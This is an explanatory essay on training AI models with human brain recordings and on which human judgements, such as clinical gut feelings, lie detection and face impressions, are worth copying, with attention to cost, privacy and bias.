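Brain data might help more with social judgement, because it is hard to write a reward for noticing sarcasm. Brain-tuning means fine-tuning a model so that its internal states predict recorded human brain activity. Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025) tried this in *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of six people watching the sitcom *Friends*. fMRI tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity.

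The researchers focused on the superior temporal sulcus, the region that helps people interpret moving faces. For each scan, they gave an audio-video model the preceding 12 seconds of the show, because blood flow responds slowly. A simple extra layer turned the model's internal states into predictions for between 100 and 700 voxels, which are small blocks of brain tissue. The brain-tuning loss was

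loss = sum over voxels of (predicted activity − recorded activity)²

Training adjusted both the model and the extra layer. Adjusting only the extra layer would have shown what the model already had in common with the brain, but would not have changed how the model processed the show.

Each of the six models learned from one person's scans of the first three seasons, about 28 hours of viewing. Brain-tuning made the models better at predicting activity in the superior temporal sulcus during the fourth season. They also became better at detecting sarcasm in sitcom clips, and the improvement remained after the researchers removed all the clips from *Friends*.

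To check whether the sitcom alone could explain the improvement, Policzer and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same three seasons with its original training task and no brain data. This copy did not become better at predicting brain activity, and the brain-tuned models beat it at detecting sarcasm.

But the brain-tuned models were no better, and sometimes worse, at recognising emotions in YouTube videos of people talking to the camera. They may have learned something specific to sitcoms, such as how actors deliver a joke. The *Friends* viewers were also following conversations between several characters, which is a different task from recognising a lone speaker's emotions.

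### Is the brain data doing the work?

Any extra training target might have improved the sarcasm scores. The copy trained only on the episodes does not rule this out, because it had no extra target. A better control would use real scans in the wrong order, so that the model still has to predict brain activity but it no longer matches what the person was watching.

Merlin and Toneva (2026) used this control in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, an experiment with scans of people reading stories. They trained language models to lose whatever information helped predict brain activity while still predicting words well. Other models were trained the same way on shuffled scans. On more than 200 language datasets, the models trained on correctly matched scans generally did worse than those trained on shuffled scans, so the information they had lost was useful. The effect was clear for two of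 the three types of model and weaker for GPT-2. Training models to predict brain activity better also improved them, particularly on grammar and meaning.

This is a good reply to the claim that similarities between models and brains are accidental, but it does not show that brain scans contain anything a model couldn't learn from text. Activity in language areas depends on what the words mean, so a model that can no longer predict that activity has probably also lost some information about meaning.

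### Moral judgement in a scanner

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tested brain-tuning on moral judgement. They used scans of people who had read about harmful or taboo acts, some of them accidental, and rated how wrong each was. The researchers trained four language models on these scans, on written moral questions from a test called ETHICS, or on both. These are the average scores on the test's questions about everyday morality:

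| Model | Questions only | Questions and scans |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% |

Two models did slightly better with the scans and two did worse. The scores varied so much between training runs that none of these differences means much.

The training also failed to make the models noticeably better at predicting brain activity. For BERT-large, the correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.217 before training and 0.213 afterwards. Because the experiment did not produce a more brain-like model, it cannot show whether such a model would be better at moral judgement. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data.

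More data would not solve every problem, because a brain scan mixes different mental processes together. Someone who reads about a taboo act may, within a few seconds, feel disgust, think about what the person who did it intended and decide which button to press. A model that predicted the scan perfectly might have learned the disgust as well as the judgement, and the developer might want only one of them.

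### How much information does a recording contain?

The case for brain data also depends on cost. Mineault and colleagues compared sources of human data by how many bits of information they supply per second. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. These are some of the rates they collected:

| Source | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Speech | 39 |
| Many kinds of visible behaviour | at most about 10 |
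| Implanted electrodes, decoding speech | 8.7 to 13.3 |
| fMRI, decoding text or pictures | 3.2 to 7.0 |
| EEG, choosing between flickering symbols | 16.9 |
| EEG, free spelling | 1.3 |
| Functional ultrasound, decoding planned movements | 0.09 |

The figures for speech and behaviour come from different research and are not perfectly comparable, since speaking is also behaviour. The highest EEG rate is misleading because people reach it by staring at a symbol that flickers at a particular speed, which produces a matching rhythm in the brain. This works well for hands-free typing but shows little about how someone thinks.

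Most of the other rates measure how fast a computer can work out what a person is trying to write, say or do, not how much it can learn about a tacit skill. Zhuang's team got one label, strong or weak, from each braking event. The events came every five or six seconds, so the labels provided at most about 0.2 bits per second.

Human comparisons are also slow. In the same study, three people took about ten hours to make 2,000 comparisons, or 18 seconds each. Each comparison had three possible answers (left, right or can't tell), so the comparisons provided at most 0.09 bits per second. The brain recordings therefore supplied more labels per hour, but they required 64 electrodes, a virtual-reality headset and the exclusion of more than a third of the volunteers.

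Brain scans compare much less favorably with speech. Suppose it costs $30 an hour to pay someone to talk and $600 an hour to scan someone's brain with fMRI. Speech, at 39 bits per second, would supply about 4,700 bits per dollar, while fMRI, at 7 bits per second, would supply 42. On these assumptions, brain scans make sense only for information that people cannot put into words or show in cheaper ways, such as by picking the odd one out of three clips.

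Better equipment could change this. Mineault and colleagues see the most potential in implanted electrodes, electrodes on the brain's surface and functional ultrasound, which has so far covered only a small part of the brain at a time. They mention a thin film of electrodes that decoded, at 45 bits per second, what its wearer was seeing, but nobody had yet used it in humans.

### What would 500 hours buy?

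*Cognitive Dark Matter*, by Mineault and colleagues, proposes about 500 hours of data as a first milestone. This figure is not based on a calculation of how much data a model needs, because researchers have not yet measured how performance improves with more brain data.

The six *Friends* viewers supplied about 170 hours of training data in total, so 500 hours is only three times as much. The model in that experiment had already trained on roughly 130,000 hours of video, so brain data would have to be far more informative per hour than video to make a large difference.

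The activity people do during those hours matters more than the total. If human drivers have about 45 emergencies per million miles, as assumed earlier, and average 20 miles an hour, then 500 hours of ordinary driving would cover 10,000 miles and probably contain no emergencies. Researchers could stage thousands of emergencies in a simulator, but the drivers would soon expect them. Games such as chess and Diplomacy avoid this problem because people make difficult decisions throughout.

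### Noise and individual differences

Brain recordings are noisy, and a pattern that means danger in one person's brain may not mean it in another's. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles*, recorded 45 hours of brain waves from 15 passengers in a simulated self-driving car. A program trained and tested on the same passenger identified dangerous moments with 85.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 77.0% when the program was tested on a different session, and to 64.9% for passengers who were not in its training data.

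Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a few people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds. This averages out much of the noise and lets a program adapt to each brain. But the model then learns from only a handful of people, who have their own habits and prejudices. If six people all misread shy colleagues as unfriendly, longer recordings will capture that mistake more clearly but won't correct it.

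Another option is to use brain signals to find useful recordings and have people interpret those recordings. Zhou, Menassa and Kamat (2025) suggest this in *Siamese Network with Dual Attention for EEG-Driven Social Learning*, because drivers' gut reactions, surprise and hesitation are hard to put into words. A program could flag moments when a driver's brain reacted strongly, and engineers could check whether the car had encountered something rare.

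Even a filter has to be fairly accurate. Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows a real hazard. A detector that classifies both hazards and ordinary clips correctly 65% of the time would raise the share of hazards among the flagged clips to about 1.9 in 1,000. At 85%, the share would be about 5.6 in 1,000, so engineers would still have to watch about 180 flagged clips to find one hazard, compared with 1,000 clips without the detector.

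### Who else could read the recordings?

Brain recordings may contain information that people did not mean to share. This matters especially for states such as malice or dishonesty, which people may have chosen to hide.

The limits of today's technology give people some protection from having their thoughts read against their will. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues used fMRI scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that people were hearing or imagining. They needed about 16 hours of scans from each person. Programs trained on other people's scans barely worked, and people could block the method by silently counting or telling themselves a different story.

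Much of this protection comes from differences between people's brains, which also make brain data hard to use for training. A method that worked on anyone after a few minutes would be very useful to AI developers, but it would remove one of the main obstacles to reading people's brains without their cooperation. In 2025, Tang and Alexander Huth reported that they could adapt their program to a new person with about an hour of scans.

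Privileged information avoids part of the problem, because only the volunteers who supply the training data need to wear sensors. Zhuang's car, for example, does not monitor its passengers' brains. A developer could also keep only what the training needs, such as whether each response was strong or weak, and delete the recordings. But Mineault and colleagues want large datasets that many researchers can reuse, which means keeping and sharing far more. Volunteers who agree to the analyses that exist today cannot know what a better program might find in the same recordings ten years later.

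Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to cover neural data in 2024, and UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in 2025. Rules written only for brain recordings would miss some easier ways to monitor people. McDuff and Kapoor note that equipment can measure a pulse without touching the person, so a camera in a car or office could collect signs of stress from people who never agreed to wear a sensor.

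## Which of these human judgements are worth copying?

Eye trackers, brain scans and careful interviews can help a developer copy human judgement more faithfully, but this is useful only if the judgement is good. Drivers are usually right when they sense that a gap is closing too fast. Voters who judge a candidate's competence by appearance may be wrong, though their impression comes just as quickly and can feel just as certain.

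### Nurses and stock traders

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions were often right. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and found they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein argue that an intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The situation must contain valid cues, which are signs with a stable link to what the person is judging. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues, which takes practice and quick, clear feedback.

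Nurses who care for very ill newborns meet both conditions, because infection changes how a baby looks and behaves, and the nurses see many babies and soon find out which ones were ill. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. In 1993, Beth Crandall and a colleague asked them about particular babies and listed the signs the nurses had noticed. Some of the signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

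A stock trader gets even more practice, and gets feedback from prices every day. But if public information could predict a stock's future price, the current price would already reflect that information, so the trader has almost nothing to learn. Traders who do well by luck may still come to believe they are skilled.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

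People can't tell from how confident they feel whether their intuition meets these conditions. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about the next candidate.

### When the copy beats the expert

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules. The experts, mostly clinical psychologists, predicted outcomes such as academic success and violence. The rules used only some of the experts' information but were more accurate in almost every study.

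Later research found a smaller advantage for rules. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology. The rules did better in 63 of them and the experts in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. Doctors do better against rules when they diagnose an illness that a patient already has. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found that doctors and rules missed a similar share of cases in 36 of 46 comparisons.

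Rules have a particular advantage when the cues are weak, because rules use the cues the same way every time. People who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg showed the effect of this inconsistency. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from 11 personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then built a statistical model of each clinician that weighted the scores as the clinician seemed to. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied.

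This was a simple form of behavioural cloning, and the models had learned only from the clinicians' answers, not from the right ones. Suppose that a clinician's judgements have a correlation of 0.30 with the truth and 0.75 with the model's. If the clinician departs from the model only at random, then

model's accuracy = clinician's accuracy / agreement with the model = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40

A copy like this removes a clinician's random errors but keeps the consistent ones. It can also do worse than the clinician when the clinician has a good reason to depart from the rule. Goldberg's clinicians had only test scores, but a doctor who meets a patient may notice something that nobody wrote down.

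### Gut feelings about sick children

Doctors in Flanders took part in a direct test of this. After seeing a sick child, they recorded whether the illness seemed serious and, separately, whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, compared these records with hospital records for 3,890 children. The doctors had judged that 3,369 of them were not seriously ill:

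| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling that something was wrong | 2 | 44 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

The chance of a serious infection rose from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 23 when there was a gut feeling that something was wrong. Such feelings were 25.5 times as common for children with a serious infection as for those without, but only six children had one, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 8 to 82.

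One of the strongest triggers for the doctors' gut feelings was a parent's concern that this illness was unlike any the child had had before. A developer could ask parents about this directly. But the recorded triggers explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings, so the doctors may also have been responding to things nobody recorded.

A larger English study was less encouraging. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Doctors and nurses reported a gut feeling about 20% of them. Of this group, 1.8% went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the others. But once the researchers allowed for signs such as wheezing, the gut feeling no longer predicted who would go into hospital. It still seemed to influence treatment,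 since 82% of the group got antibiotics, compared with 26% of the other children.

The English clinicians apparently used "gut feeling" more loosely, often for children who were plainly unwell. When Turnbull and colleagues looked only at children who had seemed mildly ill, they still found no clear link between gut feeling and hospital admission, though there were too few cases to rule one out. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study of feverish children in an emergency department, found that a doctor's sense of alarm was not a reliable sign of serious bacterial infection, but a sense of reassurance helped rule it out.

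*Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024) tested how well doctors' first impressions identified sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in critically ill emergency patients. According to a summary from the University of Maryland School of Medicine, impressions formed within 15 minutes beat all the standard screening scores. Their AUC, a measure of how well they separated patients with sepsis from the others, was 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

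A medical AI system should therefore take a doctor's gut feeling as an input and learn to predict whether the patient was ill. Training can then show how much weight to give the feeling. A system trained to predict the feeling itself would also learn to repeat the errors behind the 44 false alarms and the four missed infections.

### Lies

People are much worse at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They identified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

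If one statement in ten is a lie, people with this record would call about 40% of all statements lies, and only 12% of those would be lies. A model that copied these people perfectly would call the same statements lies.

Lie detection fails both conditions. In 2003, DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible cues and found that most had no connection with lying and the rest were generally weak. Feedback is also poor, because someone who falls for a lie may never find out. Choosing more experienced or confident people does not seem to help. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) found that neither trait was significantly related to accuracy, and that police officers and judges did no better than students.

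Many of the lies in these experiments were small ones told to strangers. People may be better at spotting lies in ordinary life, where they can check a story against the facts. If so, a developer should train the model on those facts too.

### Copy the judgement or the result?

Drivers meet both conditions for everyday braking and steering, since looming is a valid cue and they see at once whether they have slowed enough. But they get little chance to learn from emergencies. At the urban crash rate in the IIHS data, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have a police-reported crash about once every 20 years. Everyday feedback can also teach bad habits, because following too closely nearly always ends without a crash. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think that most professionals have it. For crash avoidance, the target should be the outcome (avoiding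 collisions and leaving enough room to stop) rather than a match with human drivers. Human driving is still a useful guide to things that a collision penalty doesn't cover, such as when to let someone merge.

The right training target for a social judgement depends on the question. Whether an applicant will do a job well is a factual question, and recruiters seldom learn how the people they rejected would have done. A developer should train on job performance if someone can measure it fairly, and otherwise has little basis for building the system. Whether an email sounds rude depends on how its readers react, so human judgement is the right target. It should come from people like the intended readers, because people in another country may have different ideas about politeness.

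For emotions, the best training target is usually what the person reports feeling. People who guess how a friend feels sometimes find out whether they were right, but an annotator labelling photographs never does. A model trained on the annotator's labels learns how a face looks to other people. That model would suit an actor choosing a publicity photograph, but not a hospital that wants to know which patients are in pain.

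A model should learn how confident to be from whether its own answers turn out to be right, but some human habits of self-monitoring are worth copying. Kahneman and Klein doubt that people can tell a sound intuition from an unsound one by how it feels, but they think experts can often recognise an unusual case. A doctor who notices that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar illness is judging the patient rather than their own mind, so a model could learn this from examples. A model could also learn from engineers who pass a question to a better-qualified colleague, as long as training rewards it for handing over the right questions.

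### Prejudice that nobody states

In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending about 5,000 made-up job applications to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applications with names common among white Americans got about 50% more callbacks than equivalent ones with names common among Black Americans. A much larger experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues in 2022 found a gap of about 9%.

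Few of the recruiters would have given race as a reason, and some may not have known that it affected them. A model trained to predict their decisions could still learn the preference from names, or from anything correlated with them, such as addresses. It might also apply the preference more consistently, for the same reason that Goldberg's models were more accurate than their clinicians. A recruiter may be fairer on some days than others, but the model would apply the recruiters' average preference to every application.

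Impressions of faces carry similar risks. The psychologists Over and Cook note that such impressions are rarely accurate but can influence hiring, criminal sentences and elections. *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) found an average correlation of only 0.14 between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were. If half of a group were trustworthy, picking the half who looked most trustworthy would classify about 57% of the group correctly.

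A machine can learn these impressions very well. Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, collected just over a million ratings of about 1,000 computer-generated faces for 34 attributes, including how trustworthy, smart or religious each person looked. An image model had already turned each face into 512 numbers, *z*1 to *z*512. The researchers then predicted each attribute with a simple weighted sum:

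average rating = *w*0 + *w*1*z*1 + … + *w*512*z*512

For most attributes, this explained between half and four-fifths of the variation in the ratings. The researchers could also make the same face look more or less trustworthy by adding a multiple of the weights to the face's numbers.

Peterson and colleagues make clear that the ratings reflect stereotypes and may be unrelated to what the people pictured are like. Stereotypes were the right target because the researchers wanted to study impressions. According to Chicago Booth's *Looking for a Trustworthy Face?*, a wedding photographer could use the model to find the pictures that give the right impression of a couple. But an employer who used the model's trustworthiness scores to choose staff would be treating raters' prejudices as facts about applicants.

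Models can pick up such prejudices without anyone collecting ratings. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports that CLIP, a model trained to match internet pictures with text, makes social judgements about faces. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces examples of CLIP's harmful stereotypes to a large collection of captioned pictures used to train such models.

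Developers can look for these biases by changing one thing at a time. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), researchers made two versions of a photograph that differed only in the face, then asked models which person looked better educated or easier to approach for directions. Some prompts told the model to imitate how people might judge, even if that meant using stereotypes. A biased answer to such a prompt may show only that the model knows the stereotype, and the model might not use it when screening applicants.

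### Other countries, other impressions

Most of Peterson's raters were white North Americans, and they rated faces as more familiar when the complexion was whiter and the smile was bigger. Raters elsewhere might have disagreed. In 2016, Kuba Krys and colleagues compared judgements of smiling and unsmiling people in 44 cultures. In some cultures, people thought a person looked less intelligent when smiling, and people in countries with more corruption trusted smiling people less. A hiring model trained in one country could therefore mark down applicants in another for an expression that is normal there.

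But agreement between cultures doesn't make a judgement right. People all over the world believe that liars avoid eye contact, according to Levine (2018), yet they are still not good at detecting lies. Selecting annotators who trust their instincts could make the judgements less accurate. *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* found that British and Nigerian participants with more faith in intuition were also more likely to believe that faces reveal character.

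Training a model to predict a better target can remove some of the prejudice. Black patients with arthritic knees tend to report more pain than other patients whose X-rays doctors grade as equally severe. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from the X-rays instead of copying the doctors' grades. The model's predictions explained 43% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 9% for the standard grades, so the X-rays contained signs of pain that the standard grades missed.

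Outcomes can be biased too. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much help Black patients needed.

### Should machines make human mistakes?

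A machine that behaves like a person, mistakes included, may be easier to predict and work with. If an automated car stops for a plastic bag that any human driver would ignore, the driver behind may hit the car.

The best evidence for this argument comes from tasks that people and machines do together. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained programs to play a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Programs that had practised only with copies of themselves did well with those copies but much worse with people. Those that had practised with an imitation of a human player worked better with people.

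However, the better programs had learned to work with a partner who made human mistakes, and did not have to make those mistakes themselves. A self-driving car can likewise allow for other drivers misjudging a gap without making the same error, and it can brake smoothly and signal early so that they know what it will do.

People can also get used to mistakes that aren't human, as long as the mistakes are consistent. In another 2019 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that an update that improved an AI adviser could still make the adviser and the person using it less accurate as a team. People had learned when not to trust the old version, and the new one made mistakes in different cases.

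When a person and a machine check each other's work, human-like mistakes are a disadvantage. Suppose that a doctor and a machine each miss 10% of tumours. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of tumours will get past both of them. If the machine has learned the doctor's mistakes exactly, 10% will get past both, because the machine will miss every tumour that the doctor misses.

Copying human mistakes makes most sense when the machine is meant to stand in for a person. In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a chess program trained to predict the moves of players at a chosen level, including the bad ones. Such a program can give a learner a realistic opponent, or show a teacher which mistakes a student is likely to make. Developers of automated cars also need simulated drivers with human faults, so that they can test how a car responds when, for example, another driver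 pulls out without looking.
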